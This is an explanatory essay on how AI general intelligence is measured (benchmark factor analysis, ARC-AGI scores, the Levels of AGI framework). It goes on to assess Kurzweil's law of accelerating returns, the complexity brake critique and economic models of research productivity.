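Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense than AI researchers do. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain this. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation between people. Krakauer applied the same analysis to AI models, using their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, in place of people's scores on mental tests.

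He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, although only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. If every pair of five tests had the same correlation r, that factor's share would be

(1 + 4r) / 5.

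A share of 50 percent, which is typical for people, corresponds to correlations of about 0.38, and a share of 90 percent corresponds to about 0.88. Anyone who knows one of these models' scores on one benchmark can guess its other scores quite well.

Some of this arises because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, so mixing models from several years raises every correlation. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 percent. He also compared models released close together, and found that the factor explained 92 percent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among another seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall between the two groups to laboratories beginning to specialise, after a period when they all took much the same approach of using larger models and more data.

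Seven models are a very small sample, and it is even less certain whether a second factor has emerged. For the period after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared, Krakauer had only four models on a four-benchmark version of the analysis. The first factor's share was 64 percent, but he says that four models cannot confirm a second factor. His evidence of trade-offs between skills is weaker than it looks, because subtracting a general factor on which five tests weigh almost equally pushes the average remaining correlation to about −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists. He found an average of −0.24, with most of the correlations negative, and concluded that gains in one skill come at the expense of another.

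A strong general factor is also compatible with the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found, because factor analysis compares models with one another, not with people. If every model scores zero on storing memories, scores on that test don't vary, so they contribute nothing to the factor. The benchmarks Krakauer used are also all written tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming, a much narrower range than a human intelligence test covers. His results show that the skills AI companies compete on have tended to rise together, but not that a model's general ability is broad enough to match a person's.

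### Learning new tasks

A model trained on most of the internet may do well on a test because it has seen something similar. Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are meant to prevent this by requiring little prior knowledge. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

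In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people, who solved an average of 76 percent of the easier set and 64 percent of the harder one. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on a set that the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the tests, keeps partly private. The comparison is rough because the puzzle sets differ, but the first version of the test no longer separates people from the best machines.

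In March 2025 the foundation released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. It first tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. The average participant solved about 60 percent of the puzzles they tried. The foundation's human baseline is nevertheless 100 percent, because it counts a puzzle as solvable if some people solved it, even though few individuals would solve them all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports a best score of 24 percent in the 2025 competition, which limited entrants to a small computing budget. Without that limit, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent in February 2026.

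ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how efficiently the player gets there. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, then at launch the AI's score for that level was

(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.

The foundation set h to the second-best result among first-time players of the game. A system that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. A low score can therefore mean either that a system never finished the game or that it took far more actions than that person to finish.

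The best of the leading models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two results for OpenAI's new model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. Each result comes from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test, shows it the current state of the game and passes on its moves. The 62.7 percent comes from the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so it is the score to compare with other models. The 99.9 percent comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information the model has in front of it as it plays.

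Astra learned nothing new between the two results, so the 37-point gap reflects the software around the model. Players do better at these games when they remember what earlier moves did, and the software's help with this may account for much of the gap. People rely on their own memory. Which score to compare with human players depends on whether one regards OpenAI's software as part of the system (99.9 percent) or as outside help (62.7 percent).

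OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Chollet had explained why in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version. He wrote that passing the test does not mean a system is AGI, and that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each version so far has eventually been followed by another on which AI systems initially did badly. By that standard, a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that Astra can learn this kind of game about as efficiently as people do, but whether it is general depends on how it does on the next test.

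### Levels of performance and breadth

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. *Levels of AGI* rates performance and breadth separately. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess program can be Superhuman and narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 were general but only Emerging. As Aguilera Briones notes, most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent general level, which no public system had reached.

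This standard is more demanding than it sounds because it compares systems with skilled adults. For translation, that means people who can translate. The breadth requirement is looser, because a system only has to reach the level on most mental tasks. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 70 of 100 equally important tasks and cannot do the other 30 at all. Morris and colleagues would call it Competent, but it would be well short of AGI on the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

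The framework gave researchers a useful vocabulary but no tests. Its original ratings were judgements about systems that are now three years old. To rate a current model, researchers would have to choose tasks and measure how well skilled people do them, and the result would depend heavily on whether the tasks included long-term memory.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, that AI already has human-level intelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if it has enough breadth and depth of mental ability. It need not be perfect, resemble people or do everything, because no individual person is competent in every field either. They cited the Turing test results (from tests run by a different Bergen) and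 models' performance on expert problems in mathematics and science.

The two researchers who ran those Turing tests drew a weaker conclusion. According to Dolan, they caution that passing shows only that a machine is very good at meeting people's expectations of how another person chats, not that it has genuine human intelligence. The other evidence in the comment is stronger, because solving a hard mathematics problem takes more than conversational skill. But that evidence comes mostly from the areas where GPT-5 earned 97 percent of the points, and critics of the claim are more concerned with the other areas.

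Aguilera Briones tested a cruder version of the claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. A definition based on performance on a chosen set of tasks supported this version, but definitions based on levels, a profile of human abilities or efficient learning did not. A definition based on replacing workers could not settle the claim without evidence from the labour market. Sceptics of the concept of AGI declined to answer.

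A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025. Astra's scores have since weakened the case against current systems on learning, although the ARC Prize Foundation still does not call them AGI. The finding that the same system can meet one definition and fail another is more durable. Aguilera Briones argues that the main weakness of the performance definition is the choice of tasks, because whoever makes the claim can pick tasks on which the system does well. The definition's best defence is that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid mental tasks, asking for further proof of generality can seem unjustified.

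The first criticism applies less to Chen and colleagues because they ask for breadth, but they don't say how much is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten of their areas, so they would not count a system with no long-term memory as AGI, however well it did elsewhere.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and do crosswords, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. Nobody concluded that he had lost human intelligence, which counts against a definition that treats memory storage as essential. But he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. An employer who wants an AI to take over a colleague's work for six months would have good reason to ask about its memory, even if Chen and colleagues are right that it is already intelligent.

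## Why would understanding the brain make progress exponential?

Companies built the systems behind these scores mainly by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. Kurzweil expected brain research to contribute much more. He argued that the tools for studying the brain were improving exponentially, that researchers would turn what they learned into software, and that better software would produce better tools. This is one case of his law of accelerating returns, which holds that technologies improve exponentially because each advance supplies better tools for the next. For example, the first computer designers drew everything on paper, while later designers used computers to work out many details of the next machine.

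### From brain scans to software

Kurzweil made the argument in his 2001 essay. It has five steps:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. So do the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data they produce, because scanners rely on computing and on ever smaller components.
3. With better data, researchers build working models of more and more brain regions.
4. Engineers take the methods they find in those models, improve them and put them into software.
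5. Better software speeds up research, including research on computers and brains.

He thought the easiest way to get the data was to freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and examine each one. For living brains, he hoped that by about 2030 nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would travel through the capillaries and record every connection from close by. Each region repeats the same wiring patterns many times, so a scan would only have to reveal how the region works, and engineers would not need to copy every connection.

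Kurzweil's best example of a finished model was Lloyd Watts's simulation of human hearing. Watts combined studies of particular types of neuron with data on how they connect, and wrote a program that could locate and identify sounds in real time. His company, Audience, later sold phone makers noise-reduction chips that grew out of this research. So brain research has led to a product at least once in roughly the way Kurzweil described. Kurzweil concluded that modelling was only slightly behind the supply of data and that models of every other brain region would follow.

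The last step matters most for the speed of progress. Kurzweil's company spent years training a speech recognition program on thousands of hours of recordings, and anyone could then install it in seconds. People cannot transfer a skill they have learned, such as speaking French, this way. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium.

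This also explains why he puts the singularity well after the first human-level machines. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which lists the claims in his 2005 book, he expected the computing power added each year to equal that of all living human brains by the early 2030s. He did not think that would expand intelligence enough to count as a singularity, but he expected the yearly addition to be a billion times larger by the mid-2040s.

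### The equations behind the law

Kurzweil's essay includes a small mathematical model, which covers only computers. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and the second makes knowledge grow in proportion to computing power. Putting the first into the second gives

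dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W(t) = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69/(c₁c₂), and computing power grows with it. Kurzweil considered the first equation cautious because independent improvements multiply. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better processor design doubles it again, the computer is four times as fast.

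He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too. If spending is N = N₀ · e^(gt), knowledge grows by c₂NV, and the solution becomes

W(t) = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂N₀/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)].

The exponent now grows exponentially, so the growth rate does too. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. But in the solution printed in his essay, the exponent grows only with the square of time, which is faster than exponential growth but much slower than his equations imply.

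Suppose that one unit of knowledge gives one unit of computing power per machine, and that each unit of computing adds one unit of knowledge a year. The table shows how much knowledge there is each year if spending stays fixed and if it doubles every year. The last two columns assume instead that each doubling of knowledge halves the amount of knowledge a unit of computing adds.

| Year | Fixed spending | Doubling spending | Fixed spending, falling returns | Doubling spending, falling returns |
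|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 270 | 5 | 16 |

Kurzweil's conclusion depends on c₂ being constant, meaning that a unit of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If it produces less as knowledge grows, as in the fourth column, knowledge still leads to better computers, but knowledge grows by only the same amount each year. Exponential growth returns in the fifth column only because spending doubles every year.

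The second and fifth columns are identical. A record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that knowledge compounds as Kurzweil says, unless we also know how much people spent to achieve that growth. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake amounts to a claim that c₂ falls, but their claim is about knowledge of the brain, which Kurzweil's model does not include. To apply the model to neuroscience, he would need to know how much a unit of computing adds to our understanding of the brain, and he gave no figures for that.

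### Why the limits of one technology might not matter

Kurzweil saw the long exponential growth in computing as a series of S-curves, one for each method. He counted five so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller without losing the vacuum. By then companies were already selling portable radios that used transistors.

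Kurzweil uses that example to explain why a replacement tends to be ready in time. In *celebrating* (2020), a selection of his older essays, he wrote that as a method matures, pressure builds and research money moves to possible successors. A successor usually begins in a niche where it already beats the old method. The better computers that the old method produced also help engineers design the new one. He thought the process could continue until it approached the limits of what matter and energy can compute, which he did not expect this century.

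This is a good account of how computing has avoided stalling, but it doesn't guarantee that the next method will arrive on time. The philosopher Colin McGinn, reviewing one of Kurzweil's later books, objected that the "law" was only a fortunate fact about the twentieth century. Kurzweil's forecast of the next method was also partly wrong. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips when transistors stopped shrinking, by 2019 at the latest. Chip makers do now stack some circuits, but much of the recent gain for AI has come from chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The last points on his 2024 chart are Google chips of this kind, which customers can rent but not buy.

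The overall trend has nevertheless continued. Kurzweil calculates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling about every 16 months. In a more recent talk, reproduced in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he puts the increase since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, or one doubling every 18 months for 85 years.

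But the double exponential has disappeared. In 2001 Kurzweil fitted his data on the calculations per second that $1,000 buys with the formula

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

This gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, which he took to be roughly the capacity of a human brain. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second for each connection. The formula implies about 220,000-fold growth between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times what he reports. His 2024 chart shows steady exponential growth instead.

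*super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar comparison. The recent chips it lists perform between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, at least 150 times fewer than Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Counting a chip's fastest low-precision operations narrows the gap considerably but does not close it.

Growth in the world's total computing power did accelerate for a while. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* cites two researchers' estimates that capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. This growth reflects both cheaper computers and people buying more of them, so it fits Kurzweil's model but doesn't show that prices fell faster and faster.

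Kurzweil's predicted dates depend heavily on whether growth is exponential or double exponential. In 2001 he argued that the accuracy of his estimate of the brain's capacity hardly mattered, because underestimating it a thousandfold would delay his dates by only about 9 years, and a billionfold by about 24. If growth is exponential, with computing power doubling every 18 months, the same errors would delay them by 15 and 45 years.

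### A theory of the neocortex

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil tries to turn knowledge about thought into a design. The book is about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he says makes up 80 percent of the human brain. In O'Keefe's interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), Kurzweil said that the whole neocortex runs the same algorithm, whereas much of neuroscience assumes that different regions use different ones. In his theory, the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons, and each module learns to recognise a pattern.

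The modules form a hierarchy. When someone reads, low-level modules respond to the strokes of letters, higher ones to whole letters, and still higher ones to words. Signals also travel downwards. If a coffee stain hides the last letter of "APPLE", the module for that word makes the modules for E more sensitive, so a faint horizontal stroke is enough for the reader to see an E. Kurzweil thought that nearly all thinking works this way, including memory and abstract reasoning.

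If he is right that the neocortex uses only one algorithm, researchers have much less to find out. They need to understand one module and how modules connect, rather than model hundreds of specialised regions as his 2001 plan required. The two views can be consistent, because much of the hearing system that Watts modelled lies outside the neocortex.

Kurzweil's design was a hierarchy of hidden Markov models, which infer a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a noisy one, such as a recording. They use the probability that each item follows the one before. The hierarchy would learn from experience, and genetic algorithms would tune its settings by trying many variants and recombining the best. Another module would look for contradictions in what the system had learned.

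Kurzweil had already used hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms in his speech-recognition business, and Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* is sarcastic about the coincidence that the neocortex turned out to resemble his software. According to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he was 14 when he wrote a paper proposing that the brain is essentially a pattern recogniser. By 2012 he had newer evidence, including scans suggesting that connections in the neocortex form a regular grid. But the theory and the software both came before most of the data, so they are poor support for his claim that better brain data lead to better software.

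The psychologist Gary Marcus objected on more practical grounds that a theory like this needs a working program to back it up, and that programs built on similar lines had often performed badly. Kurzweil's choice of method also soon became outdated. He was unimpressed by neural networks in 2012, but within a few years they had largely replaced hidden Markov models in speech recognition. The more general idea, that one learning method can acquire many different skills by building complex patterns from simpler ones, has done much better.

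### Does more data bring more understanding?

The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is the one from data to models. Scanners produce images, but someone still has to work out what the neurons in them are doing. Kurzweil claimed that knowledge of how the brain works was "also growing exponentially", but gave no measure of it.

Genetics illustrates the problem. Kurzweil notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, a factor of more than 30,000. Biologists have learned a great deal from the extra data, but hardly anyone would claim to understand the genome 30,000 times better.

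Even when data grow exponentially, understanding can grow much more slowly. Suppose researchers need ten times as much data for each new brain region they explain, and the data double every year. They would explain new regions at a steady rate of about one every 3.3 years. If each region instead needed the same amount of data, the number of regions explained would double every year, as Kurzweil expects. Watts's model shows that data can lead to understanding, but one success cannot show which pattern is closer to the truth.

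Kurzweil's best reply is that software can take over part of the analysis. To some extent it already has, since neural networks now do much of the tracing of neurons through stacks of brain images. This makes mapping faster, but a map does not show how the mapped circuit works.

His evidence that software improves exponentially has a similar gap. In 2001 he cited speech-recognition programs, which cost $5,000 and had a 1,000-word vocabulary in 1985, and cost $50 and had a 100,000-word vocabulary in 2000. Vocabulary per dollar rose 10,000-fold in those 15 years, but he rated accuracy, which is what the user cares about, only as "poor", "fair" and "good".

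### Did Kurzweil choose his trends?

Critics often say that Kurzweil picks the technologies that suit his argument, and aircraft are a favourite counterexample. The speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976, and Concorde, the fastest airliner to see long service, stopped flying in 2003. Jet speeds followed an S-curve and levelled off, as his account predicts, but no faster successor took over.

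Kurzweil first answered by showing more trends. His 2001 charts cover computer memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the size of the internet, as well as processors. When critics objected that he had also picked the milestones in his history of life and technology, he plotted 15 lists of key events compiled by other people and found the same acceleration in all of them. This is less convincing than it sounds, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Most lists will therefore have more entries for the last century than for the one before, even if the pace of change was constant.

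He has also narrowed the law's scope, from "all of technology" in 2001 to information technologies such as computing by 2024. The narrower version has much better evidence behind it, and jets are not a counterexample to it. But it makes the argument about the brain depend on whether neuroscience counts as an information technology. Storing and processing scans probably counts, but working out what they mean may not.

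### How his predictions have fared

The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* traces Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Many people thought the forecast absurd at the time. The table compares it with his main forecasts about computing and the brain.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in October 2026 |
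|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers match his estimate of the brain's capacity | by 2001 | 2010 | Came true two or three years late |
| Computers read documents and model what they mean | 2001 | 2010s | Language models were doing this, imperfectly, by 2020 |
| $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing | 2001 | about 2023 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Complete maps of the human brain's neurons and connections | 2001 | 2020s | Very far off |
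| Nanobots scan living brains from inside | 2001 | about 2030 | Nobody has built one |
| A machine passes a Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Language models have passed short versions |
| A functioning artificial brain | by 2013 | 2029 | None exists |

The forecasts about the brain have been the least accurate. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. To map a human brain by the end of 2030, researchers would have to double the size of the largest map about every four months.

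Attempts to score Kurzweil's predictions as a whole have given mixed results. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). Volunteers judged about half of the book's predictions for 2009 right and half wrong, while Kurzweil had graded 86 percent of his predictions for that year as correct or essentially correct. A contributor to the online discussion *Assessing Kurzweil* attributed some of the difference to method, because Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently, and a sentence such as "computers are invisible" could mean all computers, most of them or at least one. The title of IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint.

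The predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. Armstrong had 34 volunteers judge 105 statements from the same book. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. Many of the worst failures were about virtual reality. The volunteers were most often undecided about the prediction that, by 2019, everyone would recognise that the brain comprises many specialised regions, each with its own architecture. Some readers pointed out that anatomists had known this for a very long time. These scores don't justify much confidence in Kurzweil's exact dates, although volunteers on a forum aren't neutral judges and few people's 20-year forecasts would do well under such a detailed check.

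Kurzweil's 2029 forecast may turn out to be one of his best. In 2024 he remarked that an AI now has to make itself seem less capable to pass for a person. But he has predicted different things for 2029. He promised O'Keefe an artificial brain that would be funny, sexy and convincing when it expressed love, which he called the cutting edge of human intelligence. In 2002 he also publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules of the bet give each judge at least two hours with every contestant, compared with 15 minutes in the games that GPT-5 has won. If a language model wins the bet for him, it will owe much more to reading than to brain scans, although his 2001 essay gave reading a few sentences and brain scans several pages.

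## Does research get harder as knowledge grows?

In Kurzweil's equations, a unit of computing power adds the same amount of new knowledge no matter how much people already know. Allen and Greaves thought that in brain science, each discovery instead makes the next one harder. Economists have compared research effort with results in several other fields, including computer chips. In their model, research can get steadily harder while knowledge keeps growing exponentially. The model also includes a condition that determines what happens if AI takes over the research.

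### The complexity brake

For a singularity on Kurzweil's timetable, Allen and Greaves wrote in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reprints, science would need "a massive acceleration" in its understanding of the brain. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain, copy one or design an equivalent from scratch. AI Impacts sets out why Allen and Greaves expected none of these to work by 2045:

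1. Scientists won't understand the brain well enough, because brain science advances irregularly, shows no exponential trend and is subject to the complexity brake.
2. Nobody knows enough about how the brain's parts behave to turn a scan into a working copy, and that knowledge isn't growing exponentially either.
3. AI research was far from a design of its own in 2011, and the brake applies to it too.

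A complexity brake gives a reason to expect progress later than Kurzweil forecasts, whereas irregular discoveries only make his dates less certain. The examples of irregular progress include long-term potentiation (connections between neurons that are active together stay stronger afterwards), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself). Nobody could have predicted when these discoveries would happen, but an unpredictable discovery may come early as easily as late.

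*The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, quotes Allen and Greaves on why they expected complexity to slow brain science. They wrote that a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors in regular rows, while evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's circuits individually. The closer researchers look, the more variation they find. An atlas published in 2023 supports this point, sorting the human brain's cells into more than 3,000 types.

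Kling thought the same problem slowed cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that some advances have the opposite effect, because the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity that nobody knew was there. Both can be right, because after Newton astronomers had more open questions but could also predict the planets' movements from a few equations. Engineers care more about having such equations than about how many questions remain open.

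Other replies concerned the copying of brains. If Cannon is right that people can simulate a scanned system without understanding it, most of the brake no longer matters. The economist Robin Hanson also found faults in the article's reasoning, according to a commenter in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*. Hanson's later book on brain emulation, *The Age of Em* (2016), argues that a copy requires fairly little knowledge. Its builders must know how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not what those signals accomplish. That would confine the brake to the study of cells, where it could still be serious because there are more than 3,000 types to study.

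AI Impacts treats the article's claims about the pace of brain science and AI as open questions, because the article offers too little support for them and people with at least as much expertise disagree.

### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

Kurzweil argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, because the instructions for growing it have to fit into the human genome, which is small. In his reply on Edge, he put the genome's useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He used the argument again in 2011 against Allen and Greaves's claim that each circuit is individually refined.

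His figure has varied. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces a passage from his 2005 book that gives 30 to 100 million bytes. In 2010 he settled on 50 million, assigned half of that to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

Kurzweil's figure for the uncompressed genome is about right. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possible letters and so holds two bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which he rounds up to 800 million. But he overestimates how much lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing anything, can reduce this. The best programs for compressing DNA save only about a fifth, which leaves around 600 million bytes, rather than the 50 million he claims.

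His total is easier to defend as an estimate of how much of the genome matters. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves roughly a tenth of the genome, or about 75 million bytes. The brain's share is harder to estimate because most genes are active in both the brain and other organs.

Whichever total is used, the genome holds far too little information to list the brain's connections. Kurzweil assumed there are 100 trillion of them. Identifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each connection leads would fill about 460 trillion bytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the whole genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections, and Kurzweil thought those rules start from a random arrangement that then organises itself. He also pointed to repetition in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement,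 where he said a module of four types of neuron repeats about ten billion times.

The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, a year before Allen and Greaves wrote. He objected that the genome holds a collection of molecular tools and rules for when cells should use them, not the brain's design. The brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, and biologists understood only a tiny fraction of those interactions. His examples include RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. Nobody could deduce what it does from its sequence, so biologists had to change one protein at a time and measure what happened to the others.

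Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had counted the genome's bytes to rebut people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that a process can add information as it unfolds, so the amount of information at the start doesn't limit how complex the result can be. For example, nobody can tell how complicated an operating system or game is from the number of transistors in the Intel chip it runs on.

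The comparison with a chip is imperfect, because people write games elsewhere and load them onto the chip, whereas nobody installs software in an embryo. A brain does take in experience from outside, but Kurzweil could reply that an AI can learn from experience too. Myers also noted that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify. That would be a severe problem for anyone trying to copy a particular person's brain, but it is less of a problem for someone designing a new machine, who can let random starting conditions and learning produce the differences.

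Even so, Kurzweil's argument does little to rebut the complexity brake. A short design may be very hard to find. A modern encryption key is often only 32 bytes long, and no computer could find it by trying every possibility. If the brain's design fits into 25 million bytes, engineers won't have to write trillions of lines of code, but they can't tell from its size how many years of research it will take to discover.

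Later developments in biology partly support both men. In 2010 Myers wrote that nobody had solved the problem of predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence, which he called an essential first step. Ten years later AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most test proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Myers also predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive everything an unknown protein does from its sequence. He was right, because knowing a protein's shape is only part of working out what it does. Protein research was getting harder in some ways while its tools were getting much better.

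Myers's best point was that Kurzweil had no measurements of brain science. Myers argued that calling progress "exponential" predicts nothing without a starting figure and a rate, and that a penny in the bank won't become a million dollars in 20 years just because it earns interest. At 5 percent a year, it would take about 380 years.

### A model with both a brake and better tools

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of research that allows for both effects:

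dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^φ.

A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually measure by something it makes possible, such as the density of computer chips. S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects further progress.

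| φ | What existing knowledge does | How A grows if effort is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Speeds up progress more than in proportion | Faster than exponentially |
| 1 | Speeds up progress in proportion | Exponentially |
| Between 0 and 1 | Speeds up progress less than in proportion | By more each year, but by a falling percentage |
| 0 | Makes no difference | By the same amount each year |
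| Below 0 | Slows progress down | By less each year |

Allen and Greaves wrote that each further step is harder, which could describe any of the last three rows. If a step is a fixed amount of knowledge, their claim means that φ is below 0. If a step is a doubling of knowledge, φ only has to be below 1. Kurzweil's equations, with spending fixed, correspond to λ = 1 and φ = 0, with computers supplying the effort, so S grows along with A.

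Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, θ · S^λ · A^(φ−1). When φ is below 1, this rate falls as knowledge accumulates unless effort rises to compensate. The two effects balance, and knowledge grows exponentially, when

growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) / (1 − φ).

Suppose the brake is strong, with φ = −1, so that doubling knowledge halves the speed of further progress. If λ is 1 and effort grows by 4 percent a year, knowledge grows by 4 / (1 + 1) = 2 percent a year indefinitely. The table compares this with a case where effort stays constant and knowledge starts out growing at the same 2 percent.

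| Year | Knowledge, constant effort | Growth rate, constant effort | Effort growing 4% a year | Knowledge, growing effort | Growth rate, growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 75 | 2.0 | 0.5% | 20.1 | 4.5 | 2% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.4% | 54.6 | 7.4 | 2% |

When research effort grows, knowledge in the table grows exactly exponentially, as Kurzweil expects. But by the end of the century, the same percentage gain takes 55 times as many researchers, as Allen and Greaves expect. Both patterns appear in the same table, so neither rules out the other.

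The number of human researchers cannot grow forever. If one person in a thousand does research and the population stays constant, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year will require everybody after about 170 years. Growth in effort could then no longer offset the increasing difficulty of research, unless something other than people could do the work.

### What happened in chip research

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is Kurzweil's favourite kind of evidence. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They saw the same pattern across other industries, products and firms, where research effort rose substantially while research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of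 effort, fell sharply. In the 2017 working paper, they concluded that exponential growth comes from large increases in effort that offset this decline.

The chip figures also show how strong the brake was. An 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the period their chip data cover, it doubled about 21.5 times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. Call this ratio r. In steady growth,

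r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of S) = λ / (1 − φ).

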